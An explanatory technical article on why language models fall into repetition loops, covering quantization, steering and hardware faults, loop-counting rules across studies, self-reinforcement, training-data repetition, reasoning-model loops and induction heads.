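# Repetition loops in language models with corrupted or low-precision internal values

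## What is a repetition loop, and which internal values can go wrong?

A repetition loop is a failure in which a language model keeps producing the same, or nearly the same, sequence of tokens and does not stop on its own. Tokens are the words and word pieces that a model produces one at a time. The repeated unit may be a single token, a sentence or a whole stretch of reasoning, and the output usually continues until the surrounding software cuts it off at a length limit. Models whose internal numbers are intact loop occasionally. Loops can also appear when engineers round those numbers to save memory, when researchers add to them to change the model's behaviour, or when hardware faults flip bits in them.

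Most controlled experiments use small or mid-sized open models, because researchers can download them and change their internals. Loops also reach users of commercial products. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) reproduce a screenshot of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stuck in a repetition during an agent request in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. They describe such incidents as uncommon. The screenshot is evidence that deployed frontier models loop, but it is not evidence about corrupted values, because it does not show the cause and customers of a hosted model cannot inspect its weights or find out at what precision they run.

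A repetition loop is repetition that serves no request and does not end. Repetition is sometimes correct, such as when a user asks for the letter "a" a hundred times or a long table has the same phrase in every row. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (Kolawole, Jim and colleagues, 2026) studies "looped language models", which are different. These models apply one block of weights several times by design, and their output may not repeat.

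### One token through the model

Suppose the text so far ends in the token "the". The model first looks up the token's embedding, a list of typically several thousand numbers learned in training. This list is the starting state of the residual stream, a running vector for each token position that every layer updates. A layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Each uses the layer's weights to compute a result from the current residual stream, then adds that result back to the stream. The numbers computed along the way, including the residual stream, are called activations. Unlike the weights, they depend on the input.

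Attention is the part that brings in information from earlier tokens. A layer contains many attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query q, a key k and a value v. The head compares the current query with the key of every token so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

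o = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

Here d is the length of the key vector and αᵢ is the share of attention that falls on token i. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when new text arrives, so the software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. Some systems discard old entries to stay within a memory limit, so the sums in the *LoopGuard* version of the formula (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) run only over the positions still in the cache.

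After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix to get the logits, one score z for each token in the vocabulary. The probability of a token is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where T is the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens. At temperature zero, the software picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. The software then appends the chosen token to the text, the model looks up its embedding, and the cycle repeats.

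A small error in a logit can change which token the model chooses. If two candidate tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.9, and we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 52 and 48 percent. An error of 0.2 in one logit shifts those probabilities by a few points. Under greedy decoding, the same error can change which token is chosen, and the model then generates the rest of the output from a different text.

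### How long damage lasts

Rounding, an added vector and a flipped bit can affect different parts of this cycle, and the part affected largely determines how long the damage lasts.

| Internal value | What can go wrong | How long the direct damage lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Rounding for storage; a flipped bit in memory | Every step, until someone loads correct weights |
| Embedding of one token | The same faults, confined to one row of a table | Every step at which that token enters as input |
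| Activations | Rounding during computation; an added vector; a passing hardware fault | One step, or every step for as long as the rounding or the addition continues |
| Cached keys and values | Rounding for storage; a flipped bit; errors inherited from activations | As long as the cache keeps the entry |
| Logits | Rounding; a numerical fault such as overflow | One step |

A soft error is a transient hardware fault that flips one or more bits without damaging the device. If the flipped bit belongs to a stored weight, the weight stays wrong until something overwrites it, and the model uses the wrong value for every token of every user's request. The size of the error depends on which bit flipped, since some bits affect the value far more than others.

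A rounded weight introduces the same error every time it is used. Kolawole and colleagues call this a fixed error, in contrast to a fresh error, which they redraw at every call. In their looped puzzle solvers, more passes through the block partly repaired fresh errors of moderate size, while fixed errors mostly remained. They did not test ordinary language models, where each step adds a token instead of refining one state, so their terms apply to those models but their findings may not.

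The table shows the direct damage, but an error that lasts one step can also affect later steps in two ways. One is through the cache. For example, a fault might corrupt the residual stream at the output of layer 10 in a 32-layer model while it processes token 500. Layers 1 to 10 have already computed correct keys and values for that token, but layers 11 to 32 compute theirs from the corrupted stream. Those entries go into the cache, where every later token can attend to them. As Xu and colleagues point out in their analysis of loops, decoding appends new entries and leaves the earlier ones fixed, so ordinary generation doesn't correct the entries for token 500.

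A fault can also persist through the text itself. If it changes which token the model chooses, the wrong token becomes part of the input for later steps. Recomputing the cache from the text with a fault-free model would remove the corrupted keys and values, but not the wrong token. A fault in the logits can persist only through the text, because the model computes no keys or values from the logits.

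Steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations during generation, has both temporary and lasting effects. The vector is added at every step while steering is on. When the researcher switches it off, the entries it altered remain in the cache and the tokens it influenced remain in the text. A test of whether a model recovers after steering therefore has to specify what happened to the cache.

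The architecture determines how far an error can spread, but not how much harm it does. A corrupted cache entry that receives almost no attention does almost no harm. A cache with a fixed budget may also drop the entry early. Xu and colleagues used a budget of 1,024 tokens in their main experiments.

### Rounding to a few levels

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of levels. In the uniform version the levels are evenly spaced. With n bits there are 2ⁿ levels, and if they cover the range from a to b, the distance between neighbours is

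Δ = (b − a) / (2ⁿ − 1)

and a number x inside the range becomes

Q(x) = a + Δ · round((x − a) / Δ).

For numbers within the range, the rounding error is at most half a step, Δ/2. Numbers outside the range are set to the nearest endpoint, so their error can be larger.

Two bits can represent four levels in the range from −1 to 1: −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. The levels are 2/3 apart, so the largest rounding error is about 0.33. Four bits give 16 levels that are 2/15 apart, and the largest error is about 0.067, one fifth as large. With two bits, a weight of 0.05 is stored as 0.33, more than six times its original value. This is because (0.05 + 1) / 0.667 is 1.575, which rounds to 2, and level 2, counting from 0, is 0.33. With four bits, the same weight is stored as 0.067.

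Rounding a single weight has little effect. But each output of a layer is a sum Σ wᵢxᵢ over thousands of weights and inputs, and rounding changes it by Σ eᵢxᵢ, where eᵢ is the error in weight i. The errors partly cancel if they are unrelated to the inputs, but they add up if they happen to line up with a common input pattern. With rounded weights, this happens every time that pattern returns.

The error depends on the range as well as the number of bits, because both determine the step. If one weight in a group equals 4 and the range has to stretch from −4 to 4, the largest four-bit error for the other weights in the group rises from 0.067 to 0.27. Engineers therefore give small groups of weights their own scale. Kolawole and colleagues trained small puzzle solvers that, with four-bit weights, solved about 81 percent of a set of hard Sudokus when each output channel had its own scale, but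 under 8 percent when each whole weight matrix had a single scale. Practical methods depart from the formula in other ways too. The widely used GPTQ method offsets the errors from weights it has already rounded by adjusting the rest, and low-precision floating-point formats space their levels unevenly.

Codes such as W2A16 give the precision of a model's weights and activations. W2A16 means two-bit weights and 16-bit activations, W4A16 means four-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and W4A4 means four bits for both. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) compared W2A16 and W4A16 with the 16-bit original and found frequent loops with two-bit weights. The KV cache has its own precision, which these codes leave out. There is a strong commercial reason to lower it, because one processor can then serve more sequences at once. On one Nvidia B200,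 with outputs of up to 32K tokens, Alimaskina and colleagues could serve 9 sequences at once from the 16-bit Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with a 16-bit cache. An 8-bit cache raised the number to 19 and a 4-bit cache to 39.

### Single-token, phrase, semantic and non-stopping loops

The simplest loop repeats one token. Ginart and colleagues give an example from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before its answer. They ran it with greedy decoding on a competition mathematics question and applied a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's logit in proportion to how often the token has already occurred. One token repeated until its penalty grew too large, and then another token began repeating. Over a few hundred tokens, such an output is plainly a loop, although no single token dominates it.

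In a phrase loop the repeated unit is longer, often one or two sentences. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) show an example from Gemma-2B, a small open model, which was writing about stainless steel sink drains. After they raised the activations of certain neurons, the model finished its current sentence and then repeated two earlier sentences over and over. In tasks that require structured data, the repeated unit may be a code fragment or a field, as Xu and colleagues observed when they asked small models to extract entities into a strict format.

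A semantic loop keeps restating the same step or idea in different words, so a search for identical strings may not find it. It can turn into a verbatim loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, a problem from the AIME, an American high-school math competition. The problem was about pairing twelve letters into six two-letter words, each in alphabetical order. The model counted the pairings correctly, then repeatedly derived, in different phrasings, that each word is a sorted pair. Later it began repeating a single statement and never escaped the loop. On another problem, the same model made an error, reached a contradiction, started over and made the same error again, several times. In that case it repeated an entire line of argument, though it made progress within each round.

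A non-stopping output is one that reaches the length limit without finishing. Researchers often group it with loops because both use the same amount of computation, but it need not repeat anything, and a hard problem may need a longer output. To track it, Alimaskina and colleagues measure the share of outputs that hit the limit and the share in which the model closes its reasoning section and proceeds to an answer. They use the term "commitment failure" for cases where the model has already written an answer that software could extract but keeps checking and rephrasing it. Such an output may contain the correct answer but still be useless in practice, because the model never presents it as final.

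### How studies count loops

To report a loop rate, researchers have to turn these descriptions into a rule that a program can apply. Their rules differ widely.

| Study | What counts as a loop | Length limit and decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Pipis and colleagues | A 30-token sequence that appears at least 20 times (at least 10 times for models without long reasoning) | 30K tokens for reasoning models; temperatures from 0 to 1 |
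| Hiraoka and Inui | A 10-token sequence that appears three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens | Short texts; ten random tokens, then greedy decoding |
| Alimaskina and colleagues | A 20-token sequence that appears at least 4 times in the last 1,024 tokens | 32K tokens; temperature 0.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | At most 20 percent distinct tokens, a compressed size of at most 12 percent of the original, and at least 2,480 tokens, all together | 2,500 tokens; greedy decoding |
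| Ginart and colleagues | A substring of length 3 or more that repeats at least 20 times, with a check by a second language model | 24K tokens; temperatures from 0 to 1 |

The rules can disagree widely about the same output. If a model repeats a passage of P tokens exactly, a sequence of n tokens has appeared k times after n + (k − 1)P tokens of looping. For a 40-token sentence, the rule of Hiraoka and Inui detects the loop after 90 tokens, that of Alimaskina and colleagues after 140, and that of Pipis and colleagues after 790. For a 200-token paragraph, the last two figures rise to 620 and 3,830, and Hiraoka and Inui's rule never detects the loop because three occurrences do not fit into 100 tokens. For a 500-token passage, the rule of Alimaskina and colleagues also fails, because four occurrences do not fit into its window of 1,024 tokens. The rule of Pipis and colleagues still detects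 the loop after 9,530 tokens, if the limit allows that many.

The composite rule of Xu and colleagues measures the whole output, so it would undercount loops that start late. For example, if an answer began with 1,900 varied tokens, 600 of them distinct, and then repeated one sentence up to the limit of 2,500, it would still contain 24 percent distinct tokens and would not count as a loop. The rule suits their purpose, which is to study collapse that sets in early and persists.

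The studies also had different purposes. Hiraoka and Inui used their rule to select 1,000 repetitive texts from each model for closer study, so the set doesn't show how often the models loop. Xu and colleagues wrote prompts meant to induce loops, and two small models with an unmodified cache looped on 93.5 to 100 percent of them. Pipis and colleagues used ordinary competition problems. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4 percent. Comparing the 30 percent with the 93.5 percent would reflect differences in prompts and rules more than differences between models.

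Decoding settings change the reported figures even when the model and the rule for what counts as a loop stay the same. In a test by Alimaskina and colleagues, the two-bit Qwen3-32B looped in 28.8 percent of its outputs under greedy decoding and in 18.0 percent at a temperature of 0.6. The length limit also matters. A limit of 4K or 8K tokens cuts off many outputs before a long loop can develop, so a study with such a limit will report fewer loops and less waste than one that allows 32K.

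None of the rules quite matches the definition at the start of this section, because counting repeated sequences does not test whether the model would have left the loop on its own. In the same test, at a temperature of 0.6, the two-bit Qwen3-32B met the loop criterion in 18.0 percent of outputs but ran to the length limit in only 13.2 percent, so at least some of the flagged outputs ended on their own. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, also at two bits, 90.2 percent met the criterion and 93.4 percent hit the limit, so a few outputs reached the limit without meeting the criterion. Those may have been semantic loops, which Xu and colleagues concede their signals can miss, or just long attempts at a solution.

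## Why do language models repeat themselves when nothing is damaged?

Intact language models also loop, and how often depends on the model, the prompt and the decoding settings. Researchers can therefore attribute loops to damage only if they show that, with the same prompts and settings, the same model loops less when its values are intact. Researchers still disagree about what causes ordinary loops. Some attribute them to repetition in the training text, and others to how the trained network processes text it has already produced.

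### A wider search does not remove the loops

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues brought wide attention to the problem in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They tested GPT-2 Large, a model with about 770 million parameters that OpenAI released that year, on an opening about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The model continued the text using beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step instead of committing to one token at a time. With 32 partial texts, the continuation soon repeated the name of a Mexican university without end, and with 64 or more, the model stopped right after the opening.

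Language models can loop because they give repetitive text a high probability. Greedy decoding can also lead to a poor text because it picks the best next token without considering what follows. This doesn't fully explain the loops, since beam search, which searches more widely, also produced them. In human writing, token probabilities rise and fall because people regularly use words that a model gives a low probability.

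Sampling brings some of that variation back, but sampling from the full vocabulary made GPT-2's output incoherent. Tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together hold enough probability that the model regularly picks one. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. They also noticed that the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones, became more probable with each repetition.

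### Self-reinforcement

In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this effect systematically. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They then repeated a sentence up to 100 times in the context and recorded the probability the model gave each token in every copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

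They computed three figures for each copy: the average probability of its tokens, the share of tokens that were more probable than in the original sentence, and the share that were also the model's top choice, which greedy decoding would produce. The test used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of over 90 percent of the tokens in each of the three sets. With more copies, all three figures kept rising and then levelled off. Random strings showed the effect too, so it does not depend on the sentence making sense. For sentences that were probable to begin with, the figures rose faster and higher. Greedy decoding produces that kind of sentence by design, so its output is especially easy to reinforce.

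Small changes in token probability greatly change the chance of repeating a whole sentence. If each token of a 12-token sentence has a probability of 0.6, sampling reproduces the sentence about 0.2 percent of the time. This rises to 28 percent at 0.9 per token and about 89 percent at 0.99. Sampling at a temperature of 1 therefore rarely starts a verbatim loop, but it may not escape one that has already run for a while.

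In these tests the researchers supplied the repetitions themselves, but they found the same rise in probability in a loop about a lunar crater's location that the model had generated on its own. The effect can explain only why a loop continues, since something else has to produce the first repetition. Training experiments also suggest that starting a loop and sustaining one are partly separate. ScaleGrad, an earlier training method that favours tokens not yet in the text, cut the share of duplicate sentences in greedy output from 14.5 to 5.2 percent. But when Xu and colleagues gave the resulting model repeated sentences, the probabilities of those sentences still rose.

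Xu and colleagues' method, DITTO, trains a model on artificially repeated sentences and penalizes it unless each token's probability falls to a set fraction, here half, of its value in the previous copy. With DITTO, the probabilities fell as the copies accumulated, and the share of duplicate sentences dropped to 2.9 percent, compared with 0.01 percent in human text. The training has to cover long repetitions, because when they limited the artificial examples to 150 tokens, the probabilities began to rise again late in longer sequences. They leave open why networks behave this way. Later researchers have looked for the answer in particular components, such as induction heads and repetition neurons.

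### Repetition in the training data

An explanation that starts from language itself comes from Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*. They simplify the model to a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. Let B be the matrix whose entry Bᵢⱼ is the probability that word j follows word i. The probability of being back at word i after k steps is then the i-th diagonal entry of Bᵏ. To repeat a passage the chain has to go round twice, so their measure of repetition uses 2k steps:

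R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, n is the size of the vocabulary, and ζ is the share of entries in B that are not zero. The product ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. If ζn is large, each route back is one of many, and R is small. Under greedy decoding every word has exactly one successor, so ζn is 1 and the sum can grow without limit. A greedy chain can produce at most n different words before one recurs, and then it repeats the same cycle forever, unless it reaches the end-of-text token first.

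Some words make such returns easier. The inflow of word j is the sum of Bᵢⱼ over all i, and it is high when many different words lead to j with high probability. Fu and colleagues derived an upper bound on R that rises with inflow, and they attribute repetition to high inflow rather than to word frequency itself. A higher upper bound allows more repetition but does not prove that more occurs, so the claim also needs experimental evidence. When they merged high-inflow word pairs into single vocabulary items, repetition fell in both translation and language modelling.

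The Markov model cannot produce self-reinforcement. In a Markov chain, "oranges" has the same probability after "love" in the hundredth copy as in the first, whereas Xu and colleagues measured a steady rise. Fu and colleagues extend their result to general models, but only by assuming that transition probabilities vary randomly around fixed values. Self-reinforcement breaks that assumption because it makes the probabilities drift systematically. Their theory may still describe how greedy decoding first returns to an earlier word.

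Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, tested whether repetitive training data makes models repeat themselves. They measured repetition as the share of a text's two-word sequences that duplicate another in that text. They sorted each of five datasets by this measure, cut it into six parts of equal length and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Within each dataset, models trained on more repetitive text also produced more repetitive text, and their output was over ten times as repetitive as the training text.

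Repetitive documents may also differ from others in topic or style, so sorting alone does not isolate the cause. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the full training text but hid 60 percent of its repeated word sequences from the attention mechanism during training. The model still had to predict every word, but it could rely less on earlier copies. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words.

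| Duplicate two-word sequences in greedy output | Wikitext-103 | FreeLaw | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 47.1% | 51.7% | 74.0% |
| Random words hidden | 38.3% | 38.8% | 63.4% |
| Repeated words hidden | 9.8% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| Human text | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Hiding random words reduced the excess repetition a little, and hiding repeated words removed most of it. This is strong evidence that models of this kind learn to loop from repetition in their training text. It is less clear that the result favours the data over the network as the cause, because the text stayed the same and hiding words changed what the network could learn to do with it. An explanation based on copying circuits predicts the same result, since a network with less practice copying from its context should copy less.

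Copying also helps a model predict text that keeps returning to the same names and terms. Hiding repeated words raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, from 22.0 to 28.3 on Wikitext-103. Li and colleagues classified 300 repeated word pairs from that dataset. About half were grammatical, such as articles and conjunctions, and about a quarter were tied to the topic. When they hid the earlier occurrences from an ordinary GPT-2, only the topic words became noticeably less probable.

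They also re-examined the high-inflow explanation. Merging all high-inflow pairs affected 31 percent of the training words and lowered repetition from 47.1 to 41.9 percent. Merging only the pairs that repeated within a text affected 8 percent of the words and gave nearly the same result, 43.6 percent. Merging an equal number of randomly selected high-inflow pairs raised repetition to 52.4 percent. In this setup, inflow seems to have mattered mainly because it overlaps with repetition in the training text.

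Neither larger size nor instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests with good answers, is enough to prevent repetition. Among Meta's OPT models, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters but only slightly beyond that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself heavily. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, another Meta model, which started with a repetition score of 47.8 percent. The score was 15.1 percent after training on Alpaca, an instruction dataset with little repetition, and 54.1 percent after training instead on instructions they had built from the more repetitive Wikitext-103.

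### Different models from the same data

If the training data decided everything, models of similar size that learned from the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models with a simplified form of greedy decoding in which the model sees only the last two tokens:

xₜ₊₁ = the token x with the highest p(x | xₜ₋₁, xₜ)

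If the tokens A and B lead to C, the next step starts from B and C, and so on. For each model, the census applies this rule from 96 random starting pairs and records φ, the share that end at a fixed point. At a fixed point, the same token repeats forever, as in an endless run of line breaks.

Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m are transformers of similar size, both trained on a large public text collection called the Pile, but φ was 0.432 for Pythia and 0.052 for GPT-Neo. Vera Zúñiga had committed in advance to withdrawing the claim if the two fell into the same class. The difference also held at other sizes. Four Pythia models between 70 million and 1 billion parameters had values from 0.365 to 0.802, while GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion parameters never exceeded 0.052.

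The line break was the most common endpoint of the paths in all four Pythia models and the two larger GPT-Neo models. A line break usually led to another line break in Pythia, but to something else in GPT-Neo. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the corpus may determine where the paths go, and that something in the trained weights determines whether they stay there. The comparison covers only two model families, so this remains a hypothesis for others to test.

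Vera Zúñiga states explicitly that the census does not refute the training experiments of Li and colleagues. Those experiments measured how changes in training affected the output, whereas the census compared finished models that also differed in tokenizer, optimizer, data order and training schedule. Two model families trained on the same corpus can differ even if more repetition in that corpus would make both loop more. The comparison rules out only the strong claim that corpus and model size together determine φ.

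φ measures how many paths end on a single token, so it is not a loop rate. A rule that depends on only two tokens has a finite number of possible states, so every path must eventually repeat. Paths that don't end on a single token may end in longer cycles, which would look like phrase loops. φ also depends heavily on the short window. When Vera Zúñiga widened the window to 16 tokens in a companion paper, φ fell to zero in four of six models. Even nine tokens of preceding text could move a model into another class. How φ relates to loops in ordinary generation is unknown.

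Two other comparisons in the census are relevant to the data-side account. In the first, Pythia-410m had a φ of 0.458, and a version trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed had 0.427. These similar values are only weak evidence against an effect of the data, because the smaller corpus ran out during training and the second model saw much of it twice. In the second comparison, the most common endpoint was among the top tenth of tokens by inflow in 12 of 13 models, but its inflow stood out from that of 50 similarly frequent tokens in only one model. The paths ended at common tokens, which fits Li and colleagues' conclusion that inflow is not the main cause.

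### Reasoning models

Most of these studies used models that continue a piece of text, but severe loops reappeared in reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues gave the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems to nine open reasoning models and sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures. The looping rates under greedy decoding were as follows.

| Model | Answers that loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
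| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Within a family, larger models looped less, and looping declined in all the models as the temperature rose. Harder problems generally produced more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped in 51 percent of its answers to the hardest problems and 13 percent of those to the easiest. The Phi-4 models were the exception. They often found the answer and then endlessly generated announcements that they were about to present it. This happened more on easy problems because the models solved more of those.

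The OpenThinker3 models learned from answers written by QwQ-32B, a procedure called distillation. A student model that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher. Pipis and colleagues conclude that the student's learning errors are a key cause of its loops. The comparison supports that conclusion but does not show which errors matter.

One of the student's answers gives a hint. The researchers cut off its attempt at the letter-pair problem just as the final loop began, and had both models continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. The researchers then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for useful new insights. GPT-5 found a useful new insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in only 1 of the student's.

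### When the correct step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues propose that a student model loops when the correct next step is hard to learn but an easy backward step, such as restating a known fact, is always available. They formalize this in Proposition 3.1. Their proposal is related to the wider idea that models fall back on repetition when they are uncertain.

Suppose there are n kinds of situation, all equally common, and each has its own correct action. In the training data the correct action follows with probability 1 − p, and the same easy action a₀ follows with probability p in every situation. The student cannot tell the situations apart. It has to use one probability q₀ for the easy action and fixed probabilities q₁ to qₙ for the others, whatever the situation. Standard training minimizes the average loss

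ℓ = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σᵢ log qᵢ

subject to the condition that all the probabilities add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one action to another must leave the loss unchanged, so p/q₀ and (1 − p)/(n qᵢ) must all equal the same number μ. This gives q₀ = p/μ and qᵢ = (1 − p)/(nμ). The probabilities add up to 1/μ, so μ is 1 and the solution is

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n.

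The student learns the correct probability p for the easy action but spreads the remaining probability over all n candidates. With p = 0.3, a student that could distinguish the situations would give the correct action 0.7, and greedy decoding would always take it. With two indistinguishable candidates, each gets 0.35, which is still more than 0.3, so greedy decoding moves forward, although it may pick the wrong candidate. With three, each gets only 0.23, so greedy decoding takes the easy action. If that action leads back to the same situation, the model takes it again. In general, greedy decoding takes the easy action when n is greater than (1 − p)/p, which is 2.33 here.

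To test whether a real network behaves this way, Pipis and colleagues trained an 85-million-parameter transformer to navigate small graphs. In each graph, a start node leads to a root, and the root branches into five paths, one of which ends at the goal. The training examples were walks that took the correct next step with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Every step is easy except the one at the root, where the network has to work out which branch leads to the goal. By the proposition, each branch should get a probability of 0.14.

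The network did loop between the start and the root. Under greedy decoding it reached the goal in 5.5 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for picking a branch at random. The proposition also gives a rough prediction for sampling. At a temperature of 0.2, probabilities are raised to the fifth power and rescaled, so a student without memory would jump back from the root with probability 0.3⁵ / (0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.14⁵), or about 0.90, and would do so about nine times before choosing a branch. The trained network averaged 6.2 jumps from the root to the start, which is the same order of magnitude. Unlike that student, it had access to its earlier steps, and its probability of jumping back generally fell over repeated visits.

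When the paths were shorter, the network learned the correct branch and did not loop under greedy decoding. Smaller networks trained on the shorter paths did loop. One with two layers jumped back about 10 times on average, and one with a single layer about 53 times. A lack of capacity can therefore make a step hard to learn, which may be why small reasoning models loop more. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected networks after a reader pointed out an error in how the training code handled filler tokens. Their main conclusions did not change.

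### Errors that persist over time

In the second experiment, no step was hard to learn. Each training walk followed one of the five branches, chosen at random, to its end and returned to the start if the branch was wrong. A network that had learned this perfectly would give each branch a probability of 0.2 at every visit. The trained network came close, with deviations of about 0.05. Under greedy decoding, even a tiny deviation can determine which branch the network takes, and the deviations tended to favour the same branch each time. The network visited its most frequent branch 11.8 times on average and reached the goal in only 44 percent of cases.

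Pipis and colleagues compared the network's ranking of the branches on consecutive visits to the root. The top choice stayed the same in 80 percent of cases and the second choice in 60 percent. If the errors were independent between visits, the top choice would match only about 20 percent of the time. Self-reinforcement, in which taking a branch makes it more probable the next time, cannot explain the persistence of the second choice, because greedy decoding never takes it.

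The behaviour resembles that of the reasoning model that reached a contradiction, started over and made the same mistake again. Lowering the probability of each already-visited branch by 0.1 in the training walks stopped the network from revisiting branches under greedy decoding, and it then always reached the goal.

Under greedy decoding, a model can loop without self-reinforcement. In the first graph experiment, the network looped heavily, but the probability of jumping back did not build up over time. When Pipis and colleagues made one training example in a thousand an endless loop between the start and the root, that probability rose towards 1 as a loop went on. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of jumps rose from 6.2 to 33.5. A very small amount of looping text in the training data can therefore teach a network to reinforce its own loops. In OpenThinker3-1.5B, the top token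 probability also climbs towards 1 once a final loop begins, but it is not known whether real models learn to reinforce loops in this way.

### What temperature repairs

Raising the temperature helps a model leave a loop, but it doesn't correct the errors in the model's probabilities. These errors were small in the experiment with unbiased branches, where the network's walks at a temperature of 1 were as short as a perfect student's. The errors stayed large when the correct branch was hard to learn. In a variant whose training walks also explored wrong branches, the network's walks at a temperature of 1 were 2.7 times as long as a perfect student's, and it reached the goal in 72 percent of cases. Similarly, the OpenThinker3 models hardly loop at high temperatures, but their answers remain longer than those of QwQ-32B. A low loop rate at high temperature is therefore poor evidence that a model's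 probabilities are sound, whether or not its internal values have been altered.

A better model can also get stuck in a loop that is already in the text. In the attempt that kept returning to the same contradiction, OpenThinker3-1.5B later began repeating one line of arithmetic. QwQ-32B found the mistake and reached the correct answer in all five greedy continuations from the contradiction, but got stuck in the same loop as OpenThinker3-1.5B in all five from the repeated line. With sampling at a temperature of 0.7 from the repeated line, QwQ-32B made progress in 34 of 50 attempts, and OpenThinker3-1.5B in 10. Pipis and colleagues suspect that the confused text before QwQ-32B took over contributed to the looping, but they did not separate its influence from that of QwQ-32B's own errors in learning.

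## Which parts of the network keep a loop going?

Even a strong model such as QwQ-32B can get stuck in a loop already in its text, so some part of the network must respond to the repetition itself. Researchers look for that part by comparing the network's internal values before and during a loop, or by changing selected components and checking whether loops become rarer or more common. They cannot tell from the comparison alone whether a component causes repetition, because many values change once the text becomes repetitive.

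### How an induction head copies

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where induction heads promote "sat on the mat" next. The paper argues that these heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights.

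Hiraoka and Inui illustrate the same behaviour in a loop with a sequence of eleven tokens, after which the next token should be c:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | c | d | e | c | d | e | c | d | e |

The current token is the e at position 11. A head in an earlier layer has added information about each token to the residual stream of the next position, so the keys at positions 6 and 9 reflect that the token before them was e. The induction head computes a query from the current e that matches those two keys, so most of its attention goes there. Both positions hold a c, and the head's output raises the logit of c. The circuit needs two heads in different layers, so induction heads appear in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones.

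If the model outputs c, that token takes position 12. Every earlier c was followed by d, so the head now promotes d, and then e. When the model reaches the next e, at position 14, the head can copy c from three places instead of two.

These extra places can increase the head's influence. Suppose that each matching position has an attention score of 3, that every other position has a score of 0, and that 200 unrelated tokens came before the loop. In a three-token loop, each copy adds one matching position and two others. Since exp(3) is about 20.1, the matching positions in m copies together receive this share of the head's attention:

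20.1m / (20.1m + 2m + 200)

The share is 9 percent for one copy, 32 percent for five and 63 percent for twenty, and it levels off at about 91 percent with more copies. The numbers are invented, but this pattern resembles self-reinforcement.

Induction heads can match similar words as well as identical ones. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a text about a cat that sat on a mat, followed by "The dog". An induction head can treat "dog" as similar to "cat" and promote "sat". This may help explain loops that keep a template and change one word. In one of Hiraoka and Inui's texts, a model wrote "I also added a little more" with a new ingredient each time, until it began repeating the sentence about basil.

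An induction head cannot start the loop in the table, because the token e first occurs at position 5 and the head has no earlier continuation to copy. Another component has to produce the c that follows. Words also recur often in ordinary text without causing a loop, because other components make different continuations more likely.

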